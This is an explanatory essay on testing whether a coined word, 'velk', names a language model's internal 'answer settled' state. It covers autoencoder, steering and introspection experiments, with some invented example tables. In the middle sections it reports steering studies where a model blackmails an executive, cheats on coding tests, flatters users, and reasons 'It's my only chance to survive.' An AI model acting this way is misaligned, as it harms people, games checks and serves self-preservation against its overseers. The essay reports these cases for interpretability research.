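One proposal is that an autoencoder could also test the coined word itself, by adding "The model is in velk" to a description and measuring whether the reconstruction improves. The closest precedents Denamganaï cites are audits that add a sentence to a description, or reverse one of its claims, to see whether the reconstruction depends on the description's meaning.

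The reconstructor was not trained on the word "velk", so researchers would first have to teach it the word. They could use neologism learning to train the word to improve reconstruction of settled passages. As a control, they would train a second new word on shuffled labels, matched for position as in the probe's control.

They would then turn to new questions. The scores in this table are made up.

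| Text given to the reconstructor | Settled passages | Unsettled passages |
|---|---|---|
| Description alone | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Description and "velk" | 0.712 | 0.691 |
| Description and the word trained on shuffled labels | 0.703 | 0.702 |
| Description and "has settled on its answer" | 0.710 | 0.693 |

Here "velk" improves the reconstruction where the word should apply and worsens it where it shouldn't, so the reconstructor has learned something about settling. But the English phrase works nearly as well, so there is little reason to coin a word for this purpose.

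The improvement can only be small. If settling explains 2% of the variance in activations, getting it exactly right would raise the score by at most 0.02. A more sensitive measure is the error along the velk direction alone, *(v·h − v·R(z))²*, which excludes mistakes about tiles and grammar.

Šekrst and Geld's objection applies here too. A better reconstruction would show that "velk" helps to identify these activations, but not whether the state keeps the answer fixed. But the test also produces a vector, the difference between the reconstructions with and without the word. If "velk" names the state the researchers found, this vector should point in roughly the same direction as *v*, and adding it to the model's activations should make an open answer settle sooner.

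## Checking the word by steering the state and watching behaviour

Plug-in evaluation changes the prompt and measures the effect on the output. Steering changes the activations instead, so it can test whether the velk direction affects the model's behaviour. The result supports the word "velk" only if the word predicts the change in behaviour and rival explanations don't, so researchers have to write down what they expect before they start.

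### Predictions written in advance

The main prediction from velk's definition is that, given contrary evidence, a model in velk should change its answer less often than the same model does while its answer is still open. Resampling doesn't test this because its continuations contain no new evidence, so the labels could be right even if the prediction is wrong.

Other states would also make an answer hard to change. The model might not take in the evidence, might be too sure of its facts to believe it, or might stick to everything it has written. The researchers therefore need at least one prediction that distinguishes velk from these states. Suppose the model has settled on 96 tiles for a room, and a later note corrects the room's width. In separate runs, the researchers ask for the number of tiles and the length of skirting board the room needs. A model that overlooked or disbelieved the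 note would use the old width for both, while a model that hadn't settled on an answer would use the new width for both. Of the states considered here, only velk would lead the model to use the new width for the skirting board and still answer 96 tiles.

The researchers also need to decide how to score unexpected behaviour. In Anthropic's blackmail tests, strong steering away from "calm" often led the model to email the whole company about the executive's affair. That didn't count as blackmail, so the blackmail rate understated how badly the model behaved. A velk experiment could mislead in a similar way if steering made the model ramble without reaching an answer, because it would then never change its answer. Whoever scores the transcripts shouldn't know which ones come from steered runs.

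### Adding the direction and taking it away

A steering strength is hard to interpret without knowing the usual projections on the direction. In the made-up example with three-number activations, the average projection on the velk direction was 2.7 for unsettled passages and 5.2 for settled ones. Adding the direction at strength 2.5 therefore raises the unsettled average to the settled average. Strength 10 would raise it to 12.7, which the model may never reach without steering.

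Suppose researchers take 200 passages from different questions, all with the answer still open. They steer the model at two strengths and then show it the same contrary evidence each time. These results are invented too.

| Added to the activations | Average projection on velk | Answers that change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7 | 40% |
| Velk direction, strength 1.25 | 3.95 | 28% |
| Velk direction, strength 2.5 | 5.2 | 15% |
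| Random direction, strength 2.5 | about 2.7 | 39% |

The random direction is a control, since any large disturbance might make a model behave oddly. If activations have 4,096 entries, the cosine between a random direction and the velk direction is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Adding a random direction at strength 2.5 therefore disturbs the activation by the same total amount as adding the velk direction, but shifts its projection on velk by only about 0.04. Answers still change 39% of the time, so a disturbance of that total size isn't enough to keep the model from changing them.

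One random direction could be unusual, so researchers should try many. If the velk direction were no different from a random one, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of having a larger effect than all of 19 random directions, and a 1 in 100 chance with 99. Random directions are a fairly easy control to beat, because later layers may ignore most of them. Directions computed from shuffled labels, or from a real but unrelated difference such as formal versus informal writing, are better controls because they are harder to beat.

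The graded effect is useful evidence, but the smaller fall is less certain. If we treat the rows as separate samples of 200, the fall from 40% to 15% is 25 percentage points, give or take about 8, and the fall from 40% to 28% is 12 points, give or take about 9. At very high steering strengths almost any direction will garble the output, so researchers should expect the pattern to break down at some point and report where it does.

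Removing the direction tests something different, which is whether the model depends on it when it has settled without help. The usual formula for an activation *h* and a direction *v* of length one is

*h′ = h − (h·v)v*.

This sets the projection to zero, although unsettled passages in the example average 2.7. The model would then be in a state that is neither settled nor normally unsettled. It is safer to move the projection to the unsettled average:

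*h′ = h + (2.7 − h·v)v*.

In the made-up figures used earlier to illustrate Lewis's method, a late hint changed the answer at 6% of settled points, compared with 40% of open ones in the table. Removing the direction at settled points raised the rate to 41%, almost the same as for open ones. Adding it at open points lowered the rate only to 15%, which closes 74% of the gap (25 of 34 percentage points). Something other than this direction probably also helps keep a settled answer from changing.

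Steering could also affect the answer through the text the model writes. It might make the model write "the total is clearly 96", and that sentence might then keep the answer fixed whether or not any internal state does. Researchers can prevent this by steering while the model reads a fixed passage of its own earlier reasoning, and turning the steering off before the evidence appears. The wording is then identical in every row of the table, and the steering doesn't directly distort the activations at the evidence.

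With those precautions, the invented results would support the claim that, for this model and these questions, moving activations along the direction makes answers more resistant to contrary evidence, and that the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect. The skirting-board test would still have to show that this resistance is velk.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in April 2026, is the most complete real example of this approach. For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. It was not allowed to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through what characters did, said and noticed.

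The researchers averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged across all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all 171 emotions. Finally, they removed the main components of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, enough to account for half of that variation. Each vector therefore represents how one emotion differs from the others, rather than how emotional text differs from neutral text.

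The Tylenol test changed only the dose between prompts to check whether the vectors responded to meaning rather than vocabulary. In one version, the user said they felt great and had no pain. The "terrified" vector was still more active at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, so it can't simply have been reflecting the user's mood, which was cheerful in both cases. The difference appeared only in later layers. A similar test for velk would use two passages that differ in a single number, where one number leaves the answer open and the other settles it.

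#### Preferences

To test whether the vectors affected choices, the researchers wrote 64 activities and asked the model to choose between them in pairs. They converted the choices into Elo scores, a chess rating system in which beating a highly rated opponent earns more points. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

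They also measured each vector's activation while the model read about each activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. The researchers then steered with 35 of the vectors while the model read half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, if two activities were evenly matched, the steered one would then win 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

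The comparison across all 35 vectors is stronger evidence than either result alone. For each vector, the researchers observed its correlation with preference and then measured how much steering with it changed preference. The two sets of measurements had a correlation of 0.85. If steering had merely disturbed the model, its effects should not have matched the earlier correlations so closely.

This doesn't show that "blissful" is the right name for its vector. A vector's correlation with preference was strongly related to how pleasant the emotion is (0.76), so the results may mostly reflect a general difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. The name "joyful" might have fit just as well. The researchers also found that the correlations were similar across layers, while steering had a strong effect only in the middle ones. A measurement can therefore predict behaviour just as well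 at a layer where steering has little effect.

Part of the change in Elo scores may also come from strong steering making the model misread the options, rather than changing which ones it prefers. The preference experiment steered at strength 0.5, meaning that the added vector was half the typical length of an activation. Adding such a vector at right angles to an activation turns the activation by about 27 degrees. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people and steered with "blissful" at strength 0.3, it called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it stopped mentioning fraud and wrote about brightening someone's day.

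#### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The experiments on misbehaviour used much weaker steering. At strength 0.05, a vector at right angles to the activation turns it by only about 3 degrees, yet the effects were large. The table gives the rates in one blackmail scenario and in one coding task, where the model could cheat by exploiting a pattern in the tests.

| Behaviour and vector | Steered away | Not steered | Steered towards |
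|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, "desperate" | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail, "calm" | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Cheating, "desperate" | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Cheating, "calm" | 100% | 30% | 0% |

Across seven coding tasks that had no honest solution, the cheating rate rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. For "calm", the rate fell from about 65% with strong steering away to about 10% with strong steering towards it. In an observational comparison of six versions of the blackmail scenario, with 50 runs of each, the versions that led to more blackmail also tended to have a more active "desperate" vector before the model began to reply.

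The main steering results compare emotion vectors with one another instead of with random directions, but some of those comparisons are more informative than a comparison with a random direction would be. Steering towards "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so a pleasant-unpleasant difference can't explain these results, though it might explain those for preferences. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations. When steering towards "angry", blackmail peaked at a low strength and then declined, because the strongly steered model exposed the affair at once and lost its leverage.

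The researchers also tested "emotion deflection" vectors, which respond when a situation implies an emotion that the speaker doesn't express. The anger deflection vector became active as the model wrote its politely worded blackmail email, but steering with deflection vectors had little or no effect on the blackmail rate. Anyone naming a state therefore can't assume that a direction contributes to a behaviour just because it is active at the right moment.

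The vectors also affected more than one kind of behaviour. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to flatter users or agree with false beliefs, and steering away made it harsher. When a user claimed to paint future events, the model normally gave a polite list of reasons for doubt. With the "loving" vector added, it praised the paintings as "a profound gift". Someone who had tested the "calm" vector only on blackmail might have misnamed it "good conduct".

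### A replication and its misleading peaks

Hollowell (2026) later replicated part of this work in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applying the same method to Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model that had not been trained to act as an assistant. The original stories weren't public, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones to the same instructions.

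Much of the original structure reappeared. In both models, the vectors differed mainly by whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant, which accounted for about 27% of their variation. This difference correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72 in Gemma and 0.81 in Claude. A second difference, between intense and subdued emotions, matched human ratings only in later layers and with the full list of 171 words, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

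A tidy arrangement of emotions is weak evidence that the vectors track internal states, though. Hollowell repeated the calculation using only the stories' token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, and found many of the same groupings. Stories about fear and stories about panic probably give similar vectors partly because they use similar words.

Researchers often name a direction after the tokens where its projection is highest. Surprisingly, across 47,274 documents, the token with the highest projection for 90 of the 171 vectors was a number, punctuation mark, blank space or grammatical word. The top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" mostly had no relevant emotional content. Their peaks often fell on contractions such as "don't" or on citations, and an engine patent scored highly on both vectors.

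Many other peaks fell on the digit in placeholders such as "NAME_1", which had replaced people's names in a collection of chats. In the 148 cases where one of a vector's top documents contained the emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 9 times. Random directions did worse, with 66% of their peaks on uninformative tokens, compared with about 52% for the emotion vectors.

The passages around the peaks usually fit the emotion, so the vectors were detecting something relevant even where the highest-scoring token was misleading. For velk, the peak might be a full stop after the sentence that settles the answer. Someone who looked only at peaks could conclude that the direction detects full stops, or name it after whatever word came next. It is better to read whole passages, including ones with middling scores, and compare them with passages that random directions pick out.

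Vectors with different names can also respond similarly. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy group had the same highest token, and 16 vectors for kinds of fear mostly responded to the same passages, many of them about a racing heart. This resembles the jangle fallacy, although steering with "afraid" and "terrified" might still have different effects. Hollowell did no steering, so we can't tell from the replication whether the blackmail and cheating results hold in other models.

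### Whether "desperate" is the right word

Some critics argue that emotion words mislead when a state has a function with no close human equivalent, and they want new "AI-native" names for such states. Their case is reasonable for "desperate". During a long coding session, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had tasks left. Steering with the vector also increased cheating without visible distress. Perhaps it represents the pursuit of a goal under tight limits, and the panic that people associate with desperation is incidental. Similarly, the "calm" vector might reduce other states, and the "nervous" vector might make the model hesitate before it acts.

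The blackmail transcripts complicate this argument, because steering with the same "desperate" vector made the model's reasoning in them increasingly frantic. In one run, the model concluded, "It's my only chance to survive." The vector also came from stories about desperate people, so the model uses it, or something that overlaps with it, to represent human desperation. Either one state has both uses, or the averaging has combined two states that the model keeps separate.

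Researchers could test this by computing a second direction from tasks with tight limits and no distressed characters, then steering with each direction in turn. If the new direction increased cheating but never produced frantic writing, and the story direction did the reverse, the model would have two states, and the one for tight limits would need its own name. Until someone runs this test, a coined word would spare readers the associations of "desperate", but it would relabel the same vector and imply a distinction that nobody has measured.

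Anthropic cautiously uses "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion, and that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. It adds that these may work quite differently from human emotions and don't imply that the model feels anything. The model uses the same vectors for its own replies, users and fictional characters. The researchers also expect many other representations to contribute to blackmail and cheating.

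Human moods also last, whereas the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers tried to find a more lasting state by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their feelings or talked about something else. It picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the passages it scored highest in ordinary documents had little emotional content, and the researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training data.

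This matters for velk because velk is supposed to last. In the made-up tile example, the answer is settled from sentence 14 to sentence 40. A language model can use its activations from earlier in the text, so velk may not have to stay active at every sentence. The projection might be high at sentence 14 and low by sentence 20, while the answer stays fixed because later computation uses the activations from sentence 14. Removing the direction at sentence 20 would then have no effect, and researchers might wrongly conclude that it has no role. They should also try removing it at sentence 14, and at every sentence from 14 onwards.

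### What steering can't show

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of causal question. For velk, an associational question is whether answers are harder to change when the projection is high. An interventional question is whether adding the direction makes answers harder to change, on average, across the tested prompts. A counterfactual question is about a single case. The model kept 96 after reading the note about the room, but would it have changed its answer if velk had been absent? Evidence that answers one kind of question isn't necessarily enough to answer the next.

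Researchers who study models can rerun the same passage with the same random choices and the direction removed, which seems to put them in a good position to answer the counterfactual question. Joshi and colleagues point out that these researchers would still have to specify what stays fixed. If later layers rebuild the direction from earlier sentences, the answer may stay at 96 even though velk was holding it. If the removal also damages the model's arithmetic, the answer may change for a reason unrelated to velk.

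According to Joshi and colleagues, successful steering establishes a "control handle", a way of changing behaviour. Saying that the model represents a concept is a stronger claim, because it means the direction corresponds to something the model itself uses to produce that behaviour. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that about half could be read as going beyond what the methods had established. Reporting the invented steering results as "we found velk" would have the same problem.

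A direction may combine several states. Suppose the supposed velk direction is really

*v = 0.8a + 0.6b*,

where *a* is velk, *b* is inattention to new text, and the two are at right angles. Steering at strength 2.5 then adds 2.0 units of velk and 1.5 units of inattention. Answers would become harder to change, the effect would grow with strength, and random directions would do almost nothing. The results could look exactly like the invented table even if inattention caused most of the effect.

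Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of problem to telling apart two iron filings that look and weigh the same, one of them magnetised. A magnet separates them. Similarly, counting changed answers can't distinguish velk from inattention, but the skirting-board question might. They also suggest that steering may only require finding the right group of related concepts. Naming is more demanding, because a word for one concept in the group is wrong if it refers to another.

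Steering can also create combinations of activity that the model never produces by itself. At an open point, the rest of the activation may reflect a comparison between 96 and 84 tiles while the added direction indicates that the comparison is over. The model then responds to that mixture, which may be unlike any state it is in when it settles naturally. Moderate strengths reduce the problem but don't remove it, since each projection can be within its normal range while the combination is unusual. Researchers can check whether steered and naturally settled passages lead to similar behaviour on several measures, including ones they didn't use to choose the strength.

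Steering can produce the predicted result through a side effect. If it makes the model worse at multiplication, the model may keep 96 because it can't work out a new total. The researchers should measure how well the steered model solves new arithmetic problems, whether it can repeat the contrary evidence correctly, and whether its answers are still fluent and complete. Anthropic ran a similar check by asking the steered model, "What just happened?" The model generally replied that the conversation had only just begun, so the vectors weren't filling its replies with events from the stories they came from.

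Even a clean result doesn't show how the model normally settles on an answer. Adding a direction may be enough to fix an answer even if the model usually fixes its answers in some other way. Removing the direction can help test this. If removal frees the answer and the side-effect checks are clean, the model was probably relying on the direction. If removal does nothing, the direction may be irrelevant, or another part of the network may do the same job when it is missing.

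Joshi and colleagues suggest looking for evidence that a direction works in new settings, has specific effects, and combines sensibly with other interventions. Researchers could take a velk direction found on arithmetic problems and steer with it at the same strength on legal questions. They could also combine it with a direction that makes the model answer in French. If the two directions are separate, the model should write in French and resist contrary evidence about as much as it did in English. If adding the French direction removes the resistance, the velk direction may depend on English phrases that announce a conclusion.

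## Checking whether the model's own use of the word reports the state

The checks so far don't rely on what the model writes about itself. Suppose researchers teach a model to write "velk", and it does so mostly where resampling shows that the answer is settled. The word could still reflect how finished the text looks rather than the model's internal state.

### What makes a report introspective

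Researchers disagree about how strict the criteria for introspection should be. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) requires only that a self-report accurately describe an internal state and that the state helped cause the report. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini's description included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing, so they attributed the description to imitation of human writers.

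Their other example involved sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. At a low setting, Gemini's output described its recent replies as consistent and focused, and gave a correct estimate that its temperature was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as minimal introspection, because the temperature influenced the report through its effect on the replies.

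Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that anyone could have read those replies. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their tests, models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) recount in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that a model that had just written a deliberately "crazy" sentence tended to report a high temperature whatever the setting was.

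Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria, which apply to velk as follows.

| Criterion | What it requires | What it would mean for velk |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report is true | The answer is settled where the model writes "velk" |
| Grounding | The report depends causally on the state | Adding or removing the state changes whether the model writes "velk" |
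| Internality | The influence doesn't pass through text the model has already written | The report changes with the state even when the text stays the same |
| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact that it is in the state before reporting it | Something inside the model represents that the answer is settled, apart from the settling itself |

Gemini's temperature report fails the internality criterion. The fourth criterion rules out a different shortcut. If researchers activate whatever makes a model write "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love" only because "love" has become a likely next word. That answer would be true, but nothing in the model would have registered the thought before the word appeared. Velk's coiners have already faced the same distinction, between an answer being settled and the model having an internal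 signal that it is settled.

Song and Lederman's definition is awkward for a model that has been studied closely. The model wouldn't have to outperform resampling, since generating 20 continuations takes far more compute than a one-word reply. But a trained probe takes almost no compute to run. If a third party may read activations, a model could report velk correctly and still fail the definition because somebody had built a good probe. Grounding and internality seem more useful for checking a word, because they concern what the report depends on, not whether a third party could have detected the state.

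### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey tested models with *concept injection*, which means adding a known direction to a model's activations and checking whether the model notices and names it. To get the direction for each of 50 words, he recorded a Claude model's activations just before it replied to a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to report an injection before it mentioned the concept, and then name the concept correctly.

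In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. The paper reports no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so guessing is an unlikely explanation for the successes, even though the success rate is low. The reports of detection also came at the start of the reply, before the model had written any steered text that could have revealed the injection, which is good evidence of internality.

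Lindsey tested whether injections simply make a model more likely to say yes. He injected the same directions while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model didn't say yes more often. He also tested whether the model claimed detections because doing so let it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When told to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, the model still reported detecting injections in 18% of 50 trials. Random directions had to be much larger before the model reported detecting them, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

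The results depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. He also warns that models add details nobody has verified, such as the claim that an injected thought feels "overly intense". A word that a model coins for its own state will usually be one of these unverified details.

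Another of his experiments tested reports about the recent past. He filled in Claude's reply to a sentence with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. When he injected the "bread" direction into the activations from before the reply, Claude more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason. So a model's answer about what it was doing a moment ago can depend on activations stored from that moment. Although the invented reasons are a concern, this result is encouraging for velk, because an answer may settle at sentence 14 and nobody may ask about it until sentence 20.

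### Signals that don't reach the answer

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) completely separated the injection from the question. They injected a concept while the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then removed the injected concept and asked the model whether anyone had injected one. The wording of the first exchange was fixed, so the only trace of the injection was in the activations the model had stored for those tokens.

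At first, an injection barely changed the average probability of "yes", which was 0.2% without one and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model could draw on its earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's study. After that, the probability of "yes" was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

They also used the logit lens, which converts activations from earlier layers directly into word probabilities. The signal appeared around layer 48 of 64 and peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100% under injection. The last two or three layers then sharply weakened the signal.

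The same injections hardly affected questions with obvious answers, but they raised the probability of a wrong "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions where the model's answers were uncertain, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest rise for the question about injection was 39.1 points, but in several prompt conditions the answers to the uncertain questions shifted more. Part of the effect may therefore come from injections shifting the model's answers wherever they are uncertain.

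The explanation in the document may not have been what helped, either. Accuracy was highest, at 84%, when the model read meaningless filler text and then a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient. Telling the model, falsely, that researchers had changed its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document about introspection lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

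Training can hide a signal too. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Google's Gemma3-27B with 500 concepts. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, the model reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The finished assistant gave no false alarms but detected only 10.8% of injections of moderate strength. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. This result fits the researchers' earlier suspicion that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states.

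If a model rarely writes "velk", researchers can't conclude that the state is absent. They should try several neutral wordings of the question, chosen using passages separate from those in the test, and measure the probability of "velk" in the middle layers as well as in the output. Some wordings will probably make the model's reports less accurate.

### Teaching a label from the model's own activations

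An experiment by Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, is probably the closest anyone has come to teaching a model a word by pointing to its internal state. It adapts neurofeedback, in which people watch a live score computed from their brain activity and learn to change it.

The researchers gave a model sentences describing moral or immoral acts. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations over the tokens and projected the average onto a chosen direction. They labeled the sentence 1 if the projection was above the median and 0 if it was below. The prompt listed up to 256 labeled sentences and described each label as a score of the activation of the model's "brain", without explaining what the score measured. The model then had to label a new sentence.

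Accuracy rose with the number of examples. Llama-3.1-8B did best with the direction that separated moral sentences from immoral ones. It also learned labels based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and did better on components that accounted for more of the variation. In every case it fell well short of a classifier with full access to the activations.

Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to produce a given label. A model could often move its activations in the right direction when it wrote its own sentence, but the effect was much smaller when the researchers supplied the sentence. They estimate that the model could selectively control between 32 and 128 dimensions, a small part of its activation space. If velk accounts for very little of the variation in activations, a model may be unable to learn its label this way even though the state exists.

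Researchers could teach "velk" by the same method, without defining it. They would show the model 100 passages of its own reasoning, each labeled "velk" or "not velk" according to its projection on the velk direction, and then ask it to label a new one. They could check each use of the word against the projection, whereas the diarist in Wittgenstein's example has only memory to check against.

#### The labels may be in the text

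Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models in such experiments introspect. They trained simple classifiers on the sentences' token embeddings, before any layer had processed them. Given the same number of examples, the classifiers predicted the principal-component labels at least as well as the model did. For the moral direction, they shuffled the moral labels and computed a new direction from them. This direction was still well defined in the model's activations, but it no longer corresponded to anything meaningful in the sentences. The model's accuracy dropped almost to what it would have got by always giving the more common label.

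This is a serious objection to the original conclusion. It shows that a model could learn the labels by reading the sentences, although it doesn't show that the model did. The problem is hard to avoid because, without an intervention, a model's activations at any point follow entirely from the text so far. Any label computed from them, including whether an answer is settled, is therefore in principle a fact about the text. Better examples help, but the cleanest way to separate the state from the text is to change the activations without changing the text.

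*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such an experiment. The researchers gave models prompts with false claims that contradicted what the models had learned, such as that the capital of France is Rome instead of Paris. The models learned from labelled examples to report how strongly their activations represented each answer. When the researchers then injected an activation that encoded the false answer, without changing the text, the reports shifted.

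Singh and colleagues reply that a classifier given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted the labels about as well as the models did. A model might therefore base its report on the names, and the injection might disturb how it represents them. If so, the report depends on something internal, but the model isn't monitoring its beliefs. The same objection applies to "velk". An injection could change the model's estimate of how finished the text is, and the model could then report that estimate.

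Aoki and colleagues tried to remove the text's influence from the control task. Their models repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns and received a score each time, without being told that the score came from a probe for something like positive sentiment. In 45 of 120 comparisons, the models' activations or self-reports shifted significantly in the rewarded direction. But the effects were small, and the probe's readings also rose when the scores were random. Aoki and colleagues accept that failing their task doesn't prove a model lacks the ability. A model may also be able to report a state it can't change, so the result matters less for "velk" than for claims about self-control.

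### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

For a model's word to report a particular state, the model must be able to identify that state as well as detect that something has changed. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one. Qwen detected 53.9% of injections at its best layer, but its rate of correctly naming the concept did not exceed 13.9% at any layer.

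Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have resembled it. For example, they might have guessed "law" when the concept was "justice", but probably not "apple".

Lederman and Mahowald also changed the model's acknowledgement of the instructions from "Ok" to the concept they were about to inject. Qwen then named the concept correctly up to 17.7 percentage points more often and detected the injection up to 11.4 points more often. When they stopped the injection before the model replied, it named the concept far less often. They conclude that models detect that something is unusual, but name the concept correctly mainly because steering a model towards a concept tends to make it talk about that concept.

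Their controls also cast some doubt on detection. At many layers, an injection made Qwen just as likely to report that a *different* model had received one. At one of the better layers, it made Qwen report feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time. Qwen reported an injected thought more often than that, so the effect held at the better layers. But someone testing "velk" at a badly chosen layer could easily mistake a tendency to say yes for a report.

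Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect injections specifically. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these trials as injections too. When the researchers added a separate answer for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention. The Claude models that Lindsey tested might do better, but Singh and colleagues could not inject anything into them.

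#### Replies to the sceptics

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives evidence that detection is more than a bias towards "yes". If injected concepts triggered detection only by pushing the model along one "yes" direction, pushing it the opposite way shouldn't work. The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between them in each direction. In 23.3% of pairs, the model reported an injection both times. The researchers traced detection to features that respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other features that produce a default "no". Naming the concept relied on largely different, later parts of the model, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's division.

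*Latent Introspection* offers some evidence that a model can name an injected concept after the steering stops. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the injection, then asked Qwen to choose among nine concepts. In their best condition, which read the model's choice from a late layer, they recovered 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits about which concept had been injected. The model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald respond that the injection may only have made the concept's name more likely, without the model recognising anything. That would be the same problem as with "love", and a multiple-choice list doesn't remove it.

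Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked models to locate an injected concept instead of naming it. Each prompt contained ten labelled tokens. The researchers injected a concept at one of them, or at none, and the model had to answer with the token's label or "none". They scored only the first token of the reply, so the model couldn't take hints from its own reply and nobody had to interpret the answer.

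| Model | Correct position, with an injection | Correct "none", without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

The figures are averages over six ways of labelling the tokens, and guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. They are somewhat inflated, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. The results also depended on the labels. With digits in random order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection. Still, accuracy was below chance with random directions of the same size, so the models weren't responding only to the size of the disturbance.

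Two groups of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, affected the model's reports. *Gate heads* in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two *router heads* in a later layer helped select which one. When the researchers combined gate-head outputs from an injection at one token with router-head outputs from an injection at another, the model usually reported the position of the injection used for the router heads. When they replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with no injection, the model reported a position less often, even if the router heads still carried the location.

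Zou and colleagues count a report as introspective if it depends on an internal change without simply translating that change into words, so they don't accept that detecting an anomaly is an alternative to introspection. Their definition seems reasonable, and by it the models have a modest amount of introspection. This doesn't help much with "velk", though, because a model could find the disturbed token every time and still be unable to identify the disturbance as velk rather than, say, bread.

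#### Training can make reports specific

The best evidence that a model can learn to name its internal states comes from explicit training. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models on injections of 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections and named 71.2% of them correctly, with no false alarms. Gemma 2 9B rejected random noise of the same size 94% of the time. When the prompt suggested a different concept, it still named the injected one in 89% of trials.

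An eighth of the training examples contained random noise that the models had to reject, and a quarter came with a misleading prompt, so the models had practised handling both. Gemma detected concept directions computed by other methods only if they pointed roughly the same way as the ones it had trained on. The training also lowered Gemma's score on a set of school maths problems from 82.8% to 13.0%, which is another reason to train only the new word's embedding and output row. Researchers can still include unrelated directions as negative examples, as long as they save different ones for the test.

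### Comparing a model with its near twin

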